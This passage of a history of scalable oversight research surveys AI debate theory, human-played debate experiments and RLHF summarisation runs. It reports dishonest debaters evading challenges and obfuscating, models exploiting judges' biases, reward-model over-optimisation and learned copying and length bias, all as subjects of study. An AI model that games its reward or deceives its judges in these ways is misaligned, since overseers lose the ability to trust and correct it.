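The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen later found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) lets Bob respond to Alice's split in one of two ways. He can show that it is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or he can pick a subclaim at random to pursue. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support her when fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one. If she says that 50 of 99 support her, a single bad paper would overturn the result, so Bob objects and wins. In general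 his chance is at least 1/ρ in each round and 1/ρᵈ over d rounds, and repeating the debate makes him almost certain to expose a lie. Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better while human judgment remains a black box. Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ checks. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all matter, this means about 1,000 checks, so better debate rules cannot remove the 1 in 1,000 chance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had used contracts to motivate their 2023 paper, since one misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions. Such a contract is as unstable as an argument can be, and debate can handle it only while Bob can read all of it.

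Two other papers examine how much of the original set-up is needed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation with a million elementary operations, reading 23 bits is enough. Bob uses 20 to say where the error is, and the judge needs three to check that spot. The debaters are again all-powerful, so obfuscation does not arise. Chen and colleagues removed the second debater because they doubted that two AI systems would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. Their single adviser can convince a judge who makes few checks, but only if the computation is robust to some wrong answers, a condition that closely resembles stability, or if the black box has a special mathematical structure.

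Nearly all these proofs assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debate is a training method, so the models have to learn how the judge rules from its verdicts. They found problems that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters cannot learn at all. Wrong verdicts in debate also do more damage than wrong labels in ordinary learning, where k wrong labels lead to about k extra mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, the number of extra mistakes can be any chosen multiple of k. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported that debate can also backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

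### A small group with a steady question

The proofs are good evidence for continuity. In both 2018 and 2026, success meant proving that an honest debater beats a strong liar before a weak judge. Apart from the single-adviser version, the solution still has two debaters. The theorems don't depend on language models, because they treat a debater as an abstract computer and human judgment as a black box. Language models mostly supply examples, though they also make cross-examination easy, since one can question a "copy" of a debater by rerunning the model without the later messages. The worst setback came seven months after GPT-3, but it arose from logic and human debates, not from GPT-3. As Lakatos would expect, the researchers responded by keeping the idea of supervision through debate and revising their assumptions about the debaters and the arguments.

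The problem changed somewhat. The 2018 theorem covers questions whose full justification no person could ever read. Doubly-efficient debate covers arguments that a person could check completely, given enough patience. This is closer to the 2016 problem, in which human checking was possible but took too much time.

Very few people did this work before 2026. Nine people in total wrote the 2018 paper, *Debate update* and the protocols of 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 paper names only two earlier works as the main theory of debate protocols. The histories in these papers list no new protocol between 2020 and 2023, the period in which RLHF became a standard way to train language models. Much of the continuity comes from Irving, who worked on debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and then the UK AI Security Institute. While at the institute, he posted between May and August 2025 on a debate-based safety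 case (a structured argument that a system is safe), systematic human errors, prover-estimator debate and relativising. By the time Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, he was chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution.

Some theorists worked on debate independently before GPT-3, for instance in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), and more joined in 2026, at MIT, the Vector Institute and elsewhere. But in the years of the supposed break, most scalable oversight researchers were running experiments, and we can learn little about those experiments from the proofs.

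## Experiments in which people play the AI

Until language models could argue, researchers had to test debate and amplification with people standing in for the models. A skilled or well-informed person played the AI, and someone who knew less acted as the judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, illustrated the reasoning with a physicist whose pay depends on how good his answers look to a layperson. He has little reason to be careful, or even correct. If someone found rules under which honest answers earn him more, the same rules might be used to train a model that knows more than its supervisors. If no such rules can be found for the physicist, they probably can't be found for the model either.

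Researchers had people play the AI in experiments both before and after GPT-3, so these experiments allow a more direct comparison of the two periods than other evidence does. They test whether a judge can find the truth when both sides argue well, but they can't show whether training would make a model argue that well.

### Splitting the work among strangers

Ought, a research organisation, tested an assumption behind amplification: that people can break a hard question into pieces that others can answer without knowing the whole question. Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who may have copies of their own.

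Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player in a chain worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next player, who had never seen it. According to Goldhaber and Evans in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players started 40 puzzles and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. A participant recalled that reading the problem and the earlier attempts sometimes took the whole turn. But 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, and most players had little practice at dividing the work. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

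Ought then moved from dividing the work to dividing its evaluation. In one version, a judge with limited access to a text had to choose between an honest expert's answer and a malicious expert's. The team had hoped that participants would discover good strategies if given rules and feedback, as in a game. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the participants did not, and the team had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

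A more formal test followed in January 2020. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used film reviews by Roger Ebert:

1. An expert reads a whole review and writes a claim about it that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
2. True or not, she supports it with subclaims, and supports each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert adds quotations that count against each step.
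3. Each judge sees one step without the others and estimates how likely it is to hold.
4. The claim passes only if the judges accept every step.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The 69% figure is favourable to the method, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and another choice gave 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about individual steps. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

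Some of the errors occurred because meaning was spread over a whole text, a problem that had worried critics of amplification. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", by which the critic meant immature adults. The clues to their age were scattered through the review and didn't fit into a 200-character quotation, so the second expert had no good way to correct the mistake.

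Experiments of this kind also need a lot of people. Barnes told Filan that a tree of 30 subquestions takes 30 participants, because none of them is allowed to know the context, whereas a debate takes two debaters and a judge. Ought's list of outputs contains no experiment with people after January 2020. The next entries, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for having language models do the small steps. Models therefore replaced people at Ought at some point after GPT-3, but people went on playing the AI in debate experiments for longer.

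### OpenAI's debates about physics

Irving and colleagues released a web interface in May 2018 so that people could try debate. In the second half of 2019, a group in OpenAI's Reflection team that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving turned this into a research project. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts.

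The water level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice exactly fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. The honest debater has to explain this to a judge who knows little physics, while an equally well-informed opponent argues for a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

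The team originally planned to have debaters exchange statements of up to 350 characters and to have workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judge the transcripts. It would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before they saw any information, and their accuracy after they read a single explanation, which might defend the right answer or a wrong one. The second baseline is an early version of consultancy, except that the judge could not ask the adviser questions.

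The team dropped this plan after finding that the workers rushed. More seriously, debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In theory an honest debater can always steer the argument to the liar's mistake, but in practice this often did not happen. The team decided that honesty should have a clear, systematic advantage, which a statistical gain over a baseline would not show. The 90% target was also quicker to check.

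In free-text debates, dishonest debaters could evade challenges in several ways. When one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the dishonest opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also framed the problem misleadingly and then made claims that were each true within that framing, so the honest debater had to attack their argument instead of building one.

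In response, the team gave debates a fixed structure. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, with two to four supporting claims in a total of 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until only a narrow dispute is left, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate.

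The new structure exposed a problem with ambiguity, since 250 characters leave little room to define terms. In another version of the ice cube question, an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "Its displacement" can mean the water displaced by the ice alone, which increases, or by the ice and trapped air together, which does not. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings, as Alice did with the two Mrs Grays.

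This led in practice to cross-examination, the rule that also raised debate's theoretical bound to NEXP. In this example, cross-examination would mean asking an earlier copy of the dishonest debater whether the air counts. The team couldn't copy a human debater, so it relied on good faith. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the debater had to commit to that answer, and the two replayed the debate from the relevant round.

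In 2020, Barnes and Christiano made further repairs to the debate rules. Debaters who try to win as often as possible learn to exaggerate. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and a liar gives it 99.99%. The liar looks slightly better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities. They also found that a liar could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question, so they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

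GPT-3 did not interrupt this work. In August 2020, three months after its release, Barnes was recruiting people good at physics, argument and deception to play the liar (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). The judges still came from Mechanical Turk and had five minutes to judge the final round. In December the team reported the problem of obfuscated arguments, which it could not fix with another rule. Barnes and Christiano thought that theory or machine-learning experiments would suit the next questions better than more human debates, and by April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate.

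These reports are better evidence of how debate fails than of how well it works. They give no success rate for the final rules. The debaters were mostly researchers and contractors, Barnes sometimes played both sides herself, and she told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing. Even an informal test can show that a set of rules is flawed if it finds one trick that reliably beats an honest debater. Showing that honesty wins more than 90% of the time would have taken a much larger and more controlled study.

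### Reading comprehension at New York University

Researchers at New York University next studied debates between people. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The OpenAI team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but had preferred physics because its concepts were unfamiliar to the judge.

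In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story, in up to 500 characters and with quotations from the story as evidence. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations for both answers, and some saw quotations and arguments. Quotations alone gave the highest accuracy, and adding arguments did not help. The two sides had written their arguments independently, so neither pointed out the other's weaknesses, and Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns. They also released the arguments as a dataset, hoping to train models to write similar ones.

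Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They tested 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. The arguments still made no difference when the incentives were changed so that it paid judges to use their option to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Bad writing does not obviously explain the result, since the writers earned bonuses for persuading judges and annotators rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. With 16 judges, though, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

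*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to the example of the judge who has not read the novel, because its judges never saw the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them students from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions, and after each round they gave a probability for each answer. They decided when to stop, and lost a few points for each extra round.

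The study introduced consultancy under that name, having developed it in June 2023, partway through data collection. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions him for as long as she likes. He gets twice as much space per round as one debater, so the judge can receive the same amount of text as in a debate. Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF. It is harsher than ordinary RLHF because a real model may be right much more than half the time and may not be trying to deceive anyone.

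Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). With so few sessions, debate's true advantage could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The sessions were also not fully independent, since several could concern the same story, and the mix of participants changed over the months. Michael and colleagues ran partial checks for this. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

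The judges' mistakes help explain the gap. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to supply it. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater used the evidence poorly. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could reply to her final reasoning.

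### Why the results differ

| Study | Who argues | What the judge can see | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | The story for 90 seconds, and quotations | The same without arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | The story for up to 5 minutes, and quotations | The same without arguments | 72.2% against 74.8% |
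| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | One adviser, wrong half the time | 84% against 74% |

The choice of baseline probably matters most. In the 2022 studies, judges in the comparison group could skim the story and had already received the best quotations for both answers, so the studies tested whether arguments add anything to that. In 2023, judges in the comparison group heard from only one side, so the study tested whether adding an opponent helps when an adviser may be lying. The 2022 studies could therefore find no benefit and the 2023 study a benefit without contradicting each other. Nobody in the 2023 study judged from both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the benefit may have come largely from seeing evidence for both answers.

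This also limits how much verified quotations can explain. All three studies had them, and in 2023 the consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters together. But the consultancy judges had no one with a reason to quote evidence for the other answer. Quotations may do more to explain why the New York debates went better than OpenAI's, where the dispute was about concepts and the judge had no text to check the arguments against.

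Michael and colleagues put more weight on the number of turns. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect another reply, while the writers in 2022 knew that nobody would answer their rebuttals. This explanation is plausible, but later evidence from language models counts against turns as the main cause. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Unlike the judges in 2023, however, those judges could not question the debaters.

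The debaters' skill is another possible explanation. The 2023 study offers a rough test of it, because it also had GPT-4 play the debaters and consultants under the same rules. The advantage of debate disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's case. It also lied poorly, and judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). So the advantage of debate over consultancy may depend on how well the consultant lies. The evidence is thin, because neither overall GPT-4 figure differed significantly from either human one. GPT-4's honesty training may also have held it back, and the researchers did not work hard on its instructions.

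### People as debaters three years after GPT-3

Michael and colleagues used people as a stand-in for future AI systems because they wanted the strongest debaters available, and in 2023 those were still students. Their study had taken nearly a year, and they expected work on debate rules to go much faster once AI debaters were good enough. They were therefore still following Irving and Askell's plan of February 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a single break in 2019–2020. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of all three New York studies, described the debate agenda in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as a "fork" of older ideas, naming the 2018 debate paper and the work of Irving, Askell and Barnes.

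The standard of success had changed more than the design. An accuracy of 84% would have missed OpenAI's 2019 target, and the team would have looked for the trick that beat the honest debater. In 2023 the same figure counted as a success because it was ten points above a baseline. The comparison is a little unfair, as flaws in the questions put the best achievable score at about 92.5%, and the better half of the judges all reached at least 90%. Still, even when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Such errors matter when the judgments are used for training, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's predictable blind spots. The 2023 paper acknowledged that its debaters might have missed some dishonest strategies. It reported little sign of obfuscated arguments, but an average debate revealed only 3.5% of a short story, which leaves less room for such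 arguments than a chain of reasoning about physics.

GPT-3, however, does not explain this change. OpenAI's team planned in 2019 to measure gains over baselines, but gave that up within months because its debates were too unreliable for such gains to mean much. The New York group returned to the measure in 2022 in a different setting. By the time of *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael could call sandwiching the "dominant paradigm" for testing oversight, with reading comprehension as a common substitute for harder tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that a judge's accuracy relative to consultancy is the wrong measure for alignment. It proposes measuring instead how much better an AI scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge, which is close to what Barnes and her colleagues were aiming for in 2019.

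## Training runs on summaries and books

While Barnes and her colleagues had people play the part of the AI, some of the same researchers at OpenAI were training language models on human judgments. Irving had called this kind of training "zero step" debate. Whether it was the first stage of a plan depends on whether later runs gave the judge any help. OpenAI published three such runs between September 2019 and September 2021. During that period, a group led from Facebook published a related experiment on splitting questions.

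### How the loop works

All three OpenAI runs apply the 2017 reward-learning method to text instead of video clips. A language model writes two or more texts for the same prompt, such as summaries of one article, and a paid labeller chooses the best one. The rest of the training loop is the same as before, and labellers usually make new rounds of comparisons as the model improves.

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, since it too has to understand text, but its new last layer outputs a single number. Training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labellers' choices. For a choice between two summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used

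loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here x is the original text, y₁ is the summary the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other one, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary a score of 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, which gives a 73% predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first, the same as under the 2017 formula. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the scores more strongly and in the opposite direction.

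Next, the language model learns to write texts that score well. If it pursued the score alone, it would soon write texts unlike any that labellers had compared, and the scores of such texts mean little. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

R is the reward that the language model actually receives. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes summary y for text x, ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the summary that scored 1.2 has become 20 times more likely than at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 0.9. If the summary becomes 22,000 times more likely, the penalty is 1.0 and the reward falls to 0.2. A summary that scored 0.2 and kept its old probability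 would get the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model towards the higher-scoring one.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, rewarding it for text that a program classified as positive. The model produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

All three runs updated the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a batch of summaries, each summary receives a reward R, and another network estimates the expected reward. PPO makes a summary's words more likely in that context if the reward is higher than expected, and less likely if it is lower. It also limits how much a single batch can change the model. In the 2019 run, the model was trained with PPO on two million texts,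 while labellers made at most 60,000 choices per task, so most of the judgements came from the reward model.

### GPT-2 learns to copy

Ziegler and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They published the results in September 2019, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-3.

In two of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, either cheerful or rich in physical detail. For each style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, about as many as one Atari game had taken in 2017. Labellers preferred the tuned models to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. In one printed example, set at the counter of a police station, the policeman smiles in all three of the cheerful model's continuations and in none of the original model's.

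The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 comparisons each. These models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Labellers chose their summaries over ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But on both tasks, labellers preferred the output of a program that simply copied the first three sentences of the source.

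Unlike their labellers, the researchers preferred the human summaries, which they thought were accurate and captured the overall message better. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Of the 30 summaries they checked from the copying model for each task, 29 were accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Copying is also quick to check. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers could work very fast by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

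The models had learned their judges' mistakes, but the judges could have done better, because the sources were at most about 400 words long and anyone could read one in two minutes. The remedy was more careful labelling, which needs no help from other AI systems. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose choices trained it, since a high score may only show that the model has learned their habits.

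A coding error showed that the training loop optimises the reward exactly as coded, even when its sign is wrong. The error reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

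"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) shares three authors with the 2018 debate paper: Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. It argues that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all depend on language, because they require people and models to communicate and people use language to communicate complex ideas. It describes language models as unlikely to be ready for the three methods in full, and presents its own work as a step in that direction. Alongside this safety reason, it gives a capability reason, which is that imitation cannot correct every mistake a model makes and automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgment.

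In 2019 they also suggested that it might work better to ask human labellers to write descriptions of a summary's problems than to pick the best of four summaries. Two people may disagree about which of four flawed summaries is best, yet agree that a particular criticism of one of them is correct.

### Better labels and larger models

The run that Stiennon and colleagues published in September 2020 was a project of the Reflection team, led by Christiano. They trained 1.3-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter models, built like GPT-3, on Reddit posts. Most of the changes since 2019 concerned the labellers. The team hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour instead of by the summary, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers and researchers then chose the same summary from a pair 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each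 other (73%). The team also collected comparisons in large batches, which made poor labelling easier to catch than in 2019, when labels had to arrive while the model was training.

The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. To measure quality, labellers compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70%. But labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models had learned to write the longest ones allowed. Controlling for length reduced the 6.7-billion-parameter model's figure to about 65%.

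Beating the Reddit users is a modest achievement, since many people summarise their own posts badly. A commenter in the forum thread *Learning to summarize with human feedback* raised the more serious objection that the same labellers apparently both trained and graded the models, so it was no surprise that they preferred a model tuned to their choices over one that had never seen them. The commenter also objected that the results did not separate the value of the preference data from the value of the reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues conceded part of this, saying that their labels had taken thousands of hours and that they could not afford an equally large set of good human-written summaries for a fair comparison.

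The most useful result for the question of oversight was a failure reported in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The researchers weakened, in stages, the penalty that kept the model from pursuing the reward too aggressively. Labellers liked the summaries better at first. Then quality fell while the predicted score kept rising, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics, the over-trained model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

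The reward model could detect changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, reversing who did what to whom, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it also had a bias towards longer summaries that training could exploit. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. The agents of 2017 had also exploited their reward models, and a reward model that could interpret English had the same weakness.

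Nothing in this run helped the judge. At the end of the paper, however, Stiennon and colleagues said they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate a model's output. They proposed training models to help people evaluate, and cited the 2018 amplification paper for the idea.

### Questions that a model splits

By then another group had already tried a piece of amplification on language. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, worked with questions whose answers depend on two different Wikipedia paragraphs. One example is "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" A system that could answer simple questions well struggled with these. The researchers therefore trained three models:

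1. The first turns the hard question into two simple ones, such as "What profession does H. L. Mencken have?" and "Who was Albert Camus?"
2. The second answers each simple question from the paragraphs supplied.
3. The third reads the original question, the simple questions and their answers, and gives the final answer.

The researchers trained the first model without human-written examples of good splits. They collected about ten million simple questions, mostly from the web, matched each hard question with two that resembled it, and trained the model on these rough matches. Splitting raised the score from 77.0 to 80.1 on a 100-point scale that measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one. On two harder versions of the test, it raised the score by 10 and 11 points.

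In a further test, the third model did just as well when it received only the sentences that contained the simple answers, without the simple questions. The gain disappeared when it received the questions without the answers. So splitting helped mainly by finding the right sentences, which is a more limited benefit than the reasoning in small steps that Christiano had in mind.

Perez and colleagues cited the 2018 amplification paper for the strategy of using good performance on simple questions to answer hard ones. But they trained on a dataset with correct answers, so no person judged anything. They also split each question only once and did not train the answering model on the improved answers, so it did not get better at answering the simpler questions. Their paper appeared in February 2020, three months before GPT-3.

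### A tree of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the original proposals. Six of its seven authors had worked on the 2020 summaries, and the seventh was Leike. They took up the familiar problem of judging a summary without having read the novel. They tuned versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while a typical book in the training set had more than 100,000 words.

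The model summarises a book in layers:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. To follow the story, it also sees its summaries of earlier passages, as many as will fit.
3. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This leaves about 20 summaries.
4. The program joins up to eight of those at a time, and the model summarises them again.
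5. The model turns the few summaries that remain into one summary of the whole book.

Labellers can supervise any of these steps. They first write sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its summaries. The loop described above uses these comparisons. A labeller working on step 5 reads a few hundred words of lower-level summaries instead of the book. Labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

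Suppose the model misreads a passage in chapter 30 and reports that the heroine dies, when she actually emigrates. A labeller who judges the summary of that passage has the text in front of her and can catch the mistake. If nobody catches it there, the labeller who judges the summary of the whole book cannot, because her instructions were to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which at that level is a set of lower summaries that includes the false death. She might mark down a summary that left it out. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when needed. They chose the simpler version because the models could process only a limited amount of text at once and the alternative meant more work for labellers and engineers.

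"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" calls its method "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", with two differences from the 2018 experiments. A program splits the task the same way every time, whereas in 2018 the judge chose her own subquestions. Training also starts with the smallest pieces and moves up only when the summaries below are good enough, while the 2018 experiments trained on questions of every size from the start. The paper adds that the method also counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are seen as a way to help a person evaluate the higher ones.

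"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" left out amplification's last step, training the model to give the final answer directly. A model trained this way would have to read a whole book and summarise it in one go, which GPT-3 could not do.

The test used 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Human-written summaries averaged about 6. The best model's summaries scored 6 about 5% of the time and 5 about 15% of the time. On average they were clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

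This evaluation was stricter than those of 2019 and 2020. People who had not read the books supervised the training, and people who had read them judged the outcome. This setup resembles sandwiching, except that the model was not better at the task than its supervisors.

With this run, Wu and colleagues also answered part of the forum commenter's objection to the 2020 results. They had the same labellers write sample summaries and compare summaries, then trained models to summarise single passages using different mixtures of the two kinds of data. A model trained on 10,000 samples and about as many comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 samples, even though a comparison took less than a third as long as writing a sample. Because both models had learned from the same people, neither was better placed to match their preferences.

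The recursion worked less well. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, summarised whole books about as well as one trained on every layer. This was an encouraging sign that supervision on small tasks can carry over to large ones. But further training on all layers made the largest model noticeably worse, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspected that errors build up from layer to layer, so that labellers near the top compare summaries of muddled material, but they could not rule out a bug. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had raised the growth of small errors as an unresolved concern.

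Other mistakes came from splitting books into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a gentleman asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage with the request and reported a proposal of marriage. More training might not help with resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter summary to mention, or with irony that no single page shows. Wu and colleagues accepted that splitting might be "fundamentally limiting" for such tasks.

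Another comment in the forum thread shows how easily a reader can miss an error. The commenter called OpenAI's book summaries "extremely accurate" but complained that the *Frankenstein* summary missed the moral about a scientist who meddles with powers he cannot control. That summary begins with Mary Shelley, the novel's author, rescuing a stranger from a drifting sledge. In the novel, the explorer Robert Walton takes the stranger aboard.

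### What the runs kept and dropped

| Run | Kept from the proposals | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Training on human judgments, now of text | Any help for the judge |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | The same, with better judgments | Any help for the judge |
| Perez and colleagues, 2020 | Subquestions and a model that combines the answers | Human judges, repeated splitting, training the helper on the better answers |
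| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Subtasks in several layers, a model's work as an aid to the judge, training on her judgments | Subquestions chosen by the judge, a final model that does the whole task alone |

None of the four includes Irving's planned second step, a model that argues against the answer, so as a plan for debate the series stopped at step zero. It went further as a plan for amplification and recursive reward modelling. In 2020 the Reflection team wrote that it wanted models to help people evaluate, and a year later largely the same people published a run in which models did so. Lakatos described this kind of foreseen complication.

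However, the problem had moved back towards its 2016 form. Wu and colleagues defined scalable oversight to include tasks that require expertise, but their own task was hard only because books are long. The standard of success had also changed, from whether an answer was right or wrong, as in the 2018 amplification puzzles and the image debates, to how highly people rated it.

This series of training runs has no sharp break at GPT-3. The first run used GPT-2, and the second repeated it with better labels and larger models. GPT-3 mattered more for summarising books, because only the 175-billion-parameter model produced summaries that sometimes matched the average quality of human-written summaries.

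### Capability engineering or groundwork?

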